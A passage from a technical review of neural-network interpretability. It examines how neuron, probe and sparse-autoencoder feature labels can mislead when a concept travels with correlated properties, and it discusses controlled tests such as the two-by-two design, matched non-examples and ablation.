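| Artefact of collection: a photo agency's watermark | 0.95 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The units that detect a broader or narrower concept can be recognised because one of their two measures is perfect and the other is much lower. The other three units look like imperfect detectors of crosswalks. The watermark unit has the highest IoU, which can easily happen if the concept examples come from one source and most of the non-examples from another, as in AxBench.

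The Kansas State group's "cross_walk" neuron shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Some of the images that activated it strongly enough to be used in generating its label show no crosswalk. In the later test, it was also active on images found by searching the web for "central_reservation", "road, car" and "fire_hydrant". *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* suggests that other parts of the road may have triggered it, and notes that several of the images contain bushes or plants.

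The neuron's third-ranked label, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, compared with 0.994 for "cross_walk". The group used at most 1,370 images, so the difference is no more than two images. In the search test, the neuron was active on 48% of the bush pictures, 89% of the crosswalk pictures and 29% of pictures for other labels. A neuron that responded only to bushes should have been active on nearly all the bush pictures, so bushes can't be the whole explanation.

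A broader concept such as "street" may fit better, because the network was learning to recognise streets, and many streets have crosswalks, hydrants and bushes. Testing this would require comparing streets with crosswalks to similar streets without them.

### Labels that change with the text

Changing the probing set can show that a label depended on it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. They recorded the activations of the final layer's 768 neurons at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, then read the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

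Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection described. The Quora sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

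To check whether people were imagining these patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. They also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all the neurons together, so the apparent meanings were not specific to neurons.

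Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The paper's total of 25 neurons equals the sum of the counts listed for each collection, which range from five to eight. The average probably comes from fewer than 25 different neurons, each examined in several collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so even a simple classifier can identify which collection a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Finally, people can see patterns where there are none, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

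They also looked beyond the strongest activations. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether each of 915 tokens common in all four collections became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four. Some of what the neurons respond to is therefore consistent across collections, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one collection held in all the others.

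Each of these labels came from ten sentences and no non-examples, so a proper test on more Quora sentences might have ruled out "song meanings" for neuron 221. But passing that test would not have shown that the label holds for Wikipedia. The problem also occurs outside BERT. Lee and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which researchers used chat data to find a feature for refusing harmful requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

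*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels are less vulnerable. It uses The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, to study neurons that each predict one particular next token. The strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of these datasets, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one dataset explains the label. However, two is a low minimum, and a property can accompany a concept in both datasets. The paper also accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in certain contexts, such as natural language rather than code.

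### Labels that change with the images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with Network Dissection. They labelled 123 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both are collections of annotated photographs in Broden. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. The table shows five examples, including one with closely related labels.

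| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

All ten labels pass the minimum of 0.04, and there are possible explanations for some of the pairs. Runways and aeroplanes often appear together, so one of those labels may name a correlated property. Washing machines have round doors and bicycles have round wheels, so neuron 384 may respond to circles. These are guesses, and the connection between horses and pool tables is less obvious.

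A neuron might also respond to several unrelated things, with each collection showing only some of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this possibility, but report that a label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. These low scores do not rule it out, because IoU depends on how common the concept is. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. A neuron that was active on half of all dog images and 5% of other images would have an IoU, counted by image, of 0.37 in Pascal and 0.05 in ADE20K, even though it behaved the same way in both.

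They also trained *concept vectors*, which are directions that separate the activations for images with a concept from those for images without it. For 32 concepts, these vectors had an average AUROC of about 0.9 in each collection. But the two collections' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

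The vectors may differ because training on the two collections produced detectors of different properties. They could also differ because many directions can separate the same images when a layer has thousands of activations. Comparing vectors trained on two halves of ADE20K would show how much of the difference is due to the collections.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing set that resembles the network's training data. This helps avoid correlations that exist only in the probing set. But if the network learned a shortcut from a correlation in its training data, a similar probing set will contain the same correlation and won't reveal the shortcut. Finding shortcuts requires data in which the concept and the properties that usually accompany it also appear separately.

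### Detectors built from false positives

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a concept detector can perform without learning from the concept itself. Their detectors were *probes*, classifiers that learn a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so the results are about directions rather than single neurons. The network was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the 148 concepts were objects from the Broden dataset.

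1. **Train an ordinary probe** on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. **Collect its mistakes**, by running it on other images without a horse until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as horses.
3. **Train another probe** to separate those 50 images from ordinary images without a horse.
4. **Test both probes** on the same 100 images with a horse and 100 without.

On average, the ordinary probes classified 81% of test images correctly, and the probes trained on mistakes classified 74% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes trained on mistakes had about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing, even though their training images supposedly never showed the concept. The average probe of either kind would pass a minimum accuracy of 70%.

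The two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes also rely heavily on correlated properties. Their visualisations support this. The "car" probe seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

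The similarity of 0.62 between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence than it seems. The second probe was trained on images selected for their high values along the ordinary probe's direction, so the two directions would be similar to some extent whatever the images showed.

The 74% does not have this problem, but backgrounds may not be the only cause. Cows and horses both have four legs and a similar shape, so the probe could be mistaking cows for horses because it detects a broader concept that covers both. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be horses that nobody had annotated.

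The ordinary probes did learn something about the concepts themselves. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated that moving the network's activations slightly in the "dog" direction would raise the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

Training probes to match the outline of a car also helped, as they responded more to shiny metal and less to the road. Scores based on outlines, such as Network Dissection's IoU, have the same advantage, because a unit loses points for being active on the road beside a car. But they don't protect against cues inside the outline, such as shiny metal.

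### Units that may reveal a shortcut

A hidden unit in Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt, may be a shortcut that the network itself learned. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's later layers. A person then examined the 64 image regions that most strongly activated each feature.

One feature responded to regions containing hands. It was often active when the model predicted a knife or a phone, even in images where the object was absent or unclear. Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treats a hand as evidence of an object people usually hold.

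If the researchers had started from the concept "phone" and searched for the best-matching feature, they might have chosen this one, and its plausible label might have hidden the possible flaw. But they do not report how often the feature accompanied a wrong prediction, and they did not suppress it to see whether the predictions changed. The feature may have been active because there was a hand in the picture, while something else caused the model to predict a phone.

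Even units trained to detect a named concept can rely on something else. In a *concept bottleneck model*, designers train one unit for each annotated concept, and the network makes its final prediction from those units. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that showed a concept. The models still gave certain values for concepts that were completely hidden. The survey also cites Margeloiu and colleagues, whose maps of the influential pixels included irrelevant background.

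Correlated properties limit what tests on units with known functions can show. Oikarinen and colleagues treated units trained to detect bird properties as having known labels, but such a unit might recognise a wing colour partly from the habitat in the background. If so, a score that favoured the wing-colour label would still count as successful. Their missing-labels and extra-labels tests don't cover this case either, because those tests change labels at random, whereas a correlated property is present on a particular group of inputs.

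### How much correlation a method can tolerate

Correlated data do not always lead to the wrong feature. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a correlation and measured when the results began to get worse. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then set how strongly one pair of concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, was correlated.

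They used these data to train probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They found the feature that best correlated with each concept, then measured its correlation again on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. A feature that tracked science instead of positive sentiment would correlate poorly with positive sentiment on these sentences.

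The scores of the probes and of one type of autoencoder, SpADE, stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between the activations for two sentences, stayed steady up to 1.0. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best type of autoencoder, correlated properties may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

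In the example with property S, the correlation between S and the concept is 0.75. If S appeared in only 55% of the concept examples and still in 5% of non-examples, the correlation would be 0.5 at the same base rate. A unit that responded to S would then have an IoU of 0.38. It would fail the 80% rule but still pass a minimum F1 of 0.5.

A score can be steady without being high, and Mueller and colleagues describe their scores as far from ideal. When the correlation is exactly 1, the positive training sentences are the same ones that are about science, so researchers who use those sentences to choose features must choose the same feature for both concepts. On test sentences where the concepts are unrelated, that feature's correlations with the two concepts cannot both exceed 0.71. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions,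 although in theory a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough.

The experiment was also easier than most real cases. The sentences were simple, there were only four concepts, and the researchers knew which pair was correlated. They also had test data without the correlation, which someone who doesn't suspect property S would lack.

The main limitation is that the correlation was added only to the data used to find the features. The language models had already been trained on ordinary text, and their weights did not change. The results therefore apply to correlations in the data used to study a network. They do not show what happens when the network itself has learned the correlation. Such a network may have no separate feature for the concept, in which case no method could find one.

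## Controlled changes to inputs and units

Researchers can easily test whether the X-ray unit responds to the hospital's marking. They can cover the marking on scans that show lung opacity, add it to scans that don't, and record the unit's activation again. Ordinary data rarely contain enough of these combinations, so researchers create them by editing inputs or writing new ones. They can also change the unit itself and watch the network's output, which tests how the unit affects the output rather than what the unit responds to.

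### The two-by-two design

A concept and a correlated property S can occur in four combinations. The table gives invented activation rates (the share of inputs on which a unit is active) for three units.

| Unit | Concept and S | Concept only | S only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unit | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Correlate unit | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Unit that needs both | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

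In data like the earlier example, where S appeared in 90% of concept examples and 5% of non-examples, the hit rates would be 90%, 81.5% and 81.5%. All three units would pass the Kansas State group's 80% rule. The unit that needs both would also match the concept unit's false alarm rate of 5%.

Researchers can fill the two middle columns in several ways.

- **Remove the concept and keep its context**, for example by erasing the crosswalk from a street photograph. The correlate unit stays active and the concept unit doesn't. But the unit that needs both also falls silent, so this test can't distinguish it from the concept unit.
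- **Keep the concept and change its context**, for example by pasting the crosswalk into an empty field. Only the concept unit stays active. This test can't tell the other two apart.
- **Use matched non-examples**, which lack the concept but keep its usual context and surface properties, such as real streets without a crosswalk. They fill the "S only" column without any editing. In the earlier example, 95% of the non-examples had neither the concept nor S, so the ordinary false alarm rate says little about this column.

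A detector's false positives are an easy source of matched non-examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as showing a concept. Someone testing a unit could do the same, check by eye that the concept is absent, and look for what the images share.

Studies should report all four rates, because an average can hide differences between units. For the unit that needs both, adding the concept raises the rate by 85 points when S is present and by 0 when S is absent, an average of 42.5. A unit that responds to either one would have the same average, but its rate would rise by 0 when S is present and by 85 points when S is absent.

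The four rates also predict how a label will do elsewhere. If a share *q* of concept examples have S, then

hit rate = *q* × (rate with both) + (1 − *q*) × (rate with the concept only).

At a hospital that never uses the marking, *q* is 0, and the correlate unit's hit rate would be 5%.

### "Reasoning" features and the words that accompany reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, with frequent use of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by choosing sparse autoencoder features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether these features respond to the reasoning or to these words.

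1. **Find candidates.** They took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary passages from The Pile, each at most 64 tokens long. They kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two mean activations divided by the standard deviation.
2. **Insert trigger words.** For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted three of them, or a few short sequences, into ordinary passages. This fills the "S only" column.
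3. **Search for counterexamples** to the features that did not respond to the inserted words.

Across 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, the insertions raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. These figures count effects as small as *d* = 0.2. At that size, if activations were normally distributed, a passage with the inserted words would activate the feature more than an ordinary passage only 56% of the time. If only effects of at least 0.5 are counted, the range is 29% to 75%. Ma and colleagues counted the best of eight ways of inserting the words, but this raises the figures only slightly by chance, because with 500 passages on each side the standard error of *d* is only about 0.06.

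In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts, so a few large values probably account for most of the match the paper reports.

In the third step, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each remaining feature detected. It then wrote non-reasoning texts containing that pattern, and paraphrased the reasoning texts that most strongly activated the feature to avoid that pattern. A non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature to at least half its maximum on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round, and stopped once it had three false alarms and three misses.

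Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. One was strongly active on sums about sharing sweets or bananas, but inactive when the same sums appeared in impersonal language. It was also active on first-person instructions for setting an alarm clock. Gemini described the feature as detecting phrases such as "I need" and "I should".

Three exceptions do not establish a feature's error rate. A feature with a 5% false alarm rate on such texts would produce at least three false alarms in 50 attempts 46% of the time. However, the search usually ended much sooner. In the appendix, which counts 153 features rather than 248, three quarters met the stopping rule within two rounds, so at least three out of ten texts of each kind had produced exceptions. This is strong evidence against labelling those features "reasoning", although the texts were written to produce exceptions.

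### Why sparsity may favour a cue word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose each reasoning text produces an activation with two parts. The part from the cue, such as "wait", always points in one direction and has size *a*. The rest varies from text to text, with a typical total size *b* spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. A penalty λ on the size of each feature's activation subtracts λ/2 from the size in each direction and sets any size below λ/2 to zero.

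The cue loses λ/2 once. The varying part is split into pieces with a typical size of *b*/√(*k* − 1). With enough directions, nearly every piece falls below λ/2 and disappears. With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared size, while the varying part keeps about 15% if it is spread over 100 directions and about 1% if it is spread over 400.

The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning texts have nothing in common except the cue. If they also shared a direction that represented reasoning, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the model to motivate their tests, not to describe how autoencoders train. They also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that some features may mix it with cue words.

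### Passages with only the reasoning or only the words

The features in that study come from autoencoders that process one token at a time, which may itself favour single words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared these autoencoders with two token-level types, BatchTopK and Temporal, all on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their test is close to the two-by-two design.

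Wang and colleagues studied five kinds of reasoning, including planning and *backtracking*, which means revising a choice after meeting an obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model, wrote 500 passages for each kind. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature per autoencoder, and set its activation cut-off so that it was active on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. For each of the other 100 passages, DeepSeek wrote two new versions. The *cue-free* version kept the reasoning but dropped the typical words. The *cue-only* version, a matched non-example, kept the topic, the setting and some typical words but dropped the reasoning.

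The backtracking feature from one of the chunk-level autoencoders was active on 66% of the 100 cue-free passages (95% interval about 57% to 75%), compared with under 5% for both token-level types.

Wang and colleagues also average two figures over all five kinds of reasoning: the hit rate on cue-free passages and the share of cue-only passages on which the feature stays inactive. A feature that was never active would score 50%, so the difference between the activation rates on the two kinds of passage is more useful. It can be calculated by doubling the score and subtracting 100.

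| Autoencoder | Score | Cue-free rate minus cue-only rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal (token-level) | 25.9% | −48 points |
| BatchTopK (token-level) | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Joint-Chunk (chunk-level), three settings | 59.2% to 64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

Much like the correlate unit in the invented table, the Temporal features were active far more often on the words alone than on the reasoning alone. Temporal also had the highest hit rate on the original passages, so anyone choosing between these autoencoders by ordinary hit rate would have picked the one whose features depended most on the words.

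The design of the comparison favours the chunk-level features, however. Each cue-only passage had to contain words that strongly activated the two token-level features, and each cue-free passage had to avoid such words. Nobody identified and removed the chunk-level features' own cues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the token-level features, but defend it as realistic for someone searching for reasoning that lacks the usual words.

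The results also depend on how a passage's activations are combined into one number. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the cut-offs, its hit rate for original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, and the share of cue-only passages on which it stayed inactive rose by 24 points.

### Newly written examples

A simpler test measures how often a feature activates on new examples of what it seems to detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) collects the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and five more sampled in proportion to activation. A language model then writes ten similar texts, and the score is the share that activate the feature. Many features whose original examples looked coherent scored poorly, and average scores were lower for wider autoencoders.

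The prompt gives the language model the 15 texts but no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions missed or misstated something important in the examples.

A low score is evidence that the feature is narrower than its examples suggest, but a high score is much weaker evidence for a label, because texts written to resemble the originals will usually also copy the correlated property. Most of these new texts belong in the "concept and S" column, where the concept unit and the correlate unit behave alike. Each score is also based on only ten texts.

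*FADE* (2025) instead has the language model write texts from a feature's description. Its *clarity* score measures whether these texts activate the feature more strongly than texts without the concept. A low score doesn't prove that the description is wrong. For example, the description "belt" fitted one feature's activations on existing text well, but texts written from that word did not activate the feature strongly. The description was close to the right concept but too vague to produce an example from.

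### Removing, swapping and amplifying units

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested what units do, rather than what activates them, by removing some of them (setting their activations to zero). They then measured how well the VGG-16 trained on Places could still tell each kind of scene from the rest. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them lowered accuracy on ski resorts from about 81% to 64%. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for a class, its accuracy fell to about 53% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the other 492 units in the layer instead lowered accuracy by less than four points.

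The network therefore depends on a small number of units for each class. But this doesn't confirm the label "snow". A unit that responded to any large white area would also help the network recognise ski resorts, and removing it would do the same damage.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels in GPT-2 XL with a more specific intervention. They copied a neuron's activation from one input into the network's processing of another and checked whether the output changed as the label implied. For example, if a neuron represented the year in a sentence, copying its activation from a sentence about 2000 into one about 1990 should make the model continue as if the year were 2000. They found little or no effect of this kind.

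Researchers can also amplify a unit and read what the model writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has the model add 30 tokens to a text while the feature is amplified or removed, and another model judges whether the continuation matches the label. The score, called *faithfulness*, compares the best result at any amplification strength with the result after removal. Wang and colleagues also keep the best result for each feature, on a scale where 50 means no change.

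Taking the best result across several strengths inflates the score, as it does in a search over many labels. If a feature had no real effect, and its scores at five strengths varied independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of the five would average about 62.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

The claims "this unit is active when the input shows opacity" and "this unit makes the network predict pneumonia" can each be true without the other.

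A correctly labelled unit may have no effect on the output for at least two reasons. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, give the extreme case, in which one layer separates two groups of inputs completely but every weight in a later layer is zero, so the difference between the groups never reaches the output. A more common reason may be that several units carry the same information, so removing one changes little. The lack of an effect in Huang and colleagues' test could mean either that the labels were wrong or that other neurons carried the same information.

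Ma and colleagues amplified three of their leading "reasoning" features in Gemma-3-12B by adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. They describe the overall effects as minimal changes or degradations, but two of these drops are large and end below the 25% expected from guessing. The drops show that the features can affect the output, perhaps only by disrupting the model's writing, but they are not evidence that the features detect reasoning.

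An output test also can't correct a label that is wrong about which inputs a unit detects. If the X-ray network relies on the hospital marking, removing the unit that detects the marking will lower the network's pneumonia predictions. Removing a unit that really detects opacity would also lower them, so only the input tests can distinguish the two units.

Papers use the word "spurious" in nearly opposite senses. Walker and colleagues call a feature spurious if the network represents it but doesn't use it. In work on shortcuts, a feature is spurious if the network uses it even though it isn't part of the concept.

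### Finding shortcuts from connection weights

The tests so far require someone to first suspect a particular correlated property. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find shortcuts without choosing a property in advance. They study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. For each network they train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the computation in the network's layers, so its weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another.

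For a given class, they take a target feature that strongly influences that class. They sort the features that feed into it by connection weight and by how often each is active together with the target feature on images of the class.

- A high weight and frequent co-activation suggest a "causal" concept.
- A low weight and frequent co-activation suggest something common in the images that the network ignores.
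- A high weight and rare co-activation suggest a spurious concept, because the network relies on something that seldom accompanies the class.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, but these are the only two classes shown.

The rule would miss the kind of shortcut in the X-ray example. A marking that appears on nearly every scan with opacity would usually be active together with the target feature, so the rule would count it as causal. Chen and colleagues define a concept as spurious if it rarely occurs with the class in unbiased data, and they combine images from three collections to approximate such data. That helps only if the collections don't share the correlation. The rule could also label a real part of an object as spurious if photographs seldom show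 it, such as a hummingbird's tongue.

Connection weights can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues note that they can be large between unrelated features, so they normally multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together. They tested this adjustment by replacing the ten highest-ranked features for a class with their average values. Over 50 classes, mean accuracy in the ImageNet transformer fell from 70% to 44% when they ranked features by adjusted weight, to 60% when they used unadjusted weight, and to 66% when they chose features at random. The adjusted weights therefore reflect what the network uses. But accidental connections are most likely between features that have a high weight and are rarely active together, so each of these features needs its own removal test.

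They also tried to remove a known shortcut using CLIP and Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, each shown on both land and water backgrounds. A classifier trained on CLIP's output recognised 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. They found the features involved in classifying images with each background, and replaced those that mattered for only one background with their averages. Accuracy rose to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell to 95% for landbirds on land. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen active features instead lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%.

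Part of the gain could come from making the classifier more likely to output "waterbird". If its scores for the two kinds of bird followed bell curves of equal width, shifting its threshold until landbird accuracy fell to 95% would alone raise waterbird accuracy to about 64%. Results for birds on water would help settle this, but the comparison covers only the two groups on land. The method also needs training images sorted by background, so users must know the shortcut before they can remove it. Chen and colleagues say that their connection maps do not fully capture causal relations.

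### Unnatural edits, generated text and unclear boundaries

Edited inputs can be unlike anything in the network's training data. For example, three stray tokens at the start of a passage break its grammar, and a unit might respond to the broken grammar rather than to the tokens. Putting random words in the same places would show how much of the effect comes from the disruption. Changes to units raise the same concern, since setting a feature to twice its maximum activation gives it a value that never occurs in normal use. Replacing an activation with its average, as Chen and colleagues do, usually disrupts the network less than setting it to zero. Unedited matched non-examples avoid the problem, but they may differ from the concept examples in unnoticed ways.

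Generated text looks more natural but has regularities of its own. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a model for grammatical sentences of 15 to 30 words that each unambiguously match the feature's description. Real text contains fragments, typing errors and borderline cases, so the hit rate on generated sentences may be higher or lower than in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues had one model write both the examples and the matched non-examples, which prevents a feature from separating them by author. Their ordinary documents, in the "neither" column, came from The Pile, so a feature could still separate those from the generated text by author.

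The hardest objection is that some concepts have no clear boundary with their context. One of the texts that Gemini wrote as non-reasoning describes a prisoner who has to hide from the guards, reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a knife. Wang and colleagues define planning as organising actions towards a goal. Under that definition, the text would be an example of the concept, and a feature for it should activate. Some of Gemini's paraphrases have the opposite problem of containing too little of the concept. One states that ethical risks in AI are greatest during data collection, which involves hardly any reasoning, so a feature that stays inactive on it misses little.

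In such cases, part of the measured error comes from the definition of the concept rather than from the feature. This does not explain all the failures, because many of the 248 features also failed on plain arithmetic in impersonal wording. A narrow concept such as backtracking is easier to test than "reasoning", because people are more likely to agree on whether a passage contains it. Researchers can measure that agreement by having several people sort the inputs into the four columns before anyone records the unit's activations. If they often disagree about a column, its activation rate is weak evidence for or against the label.
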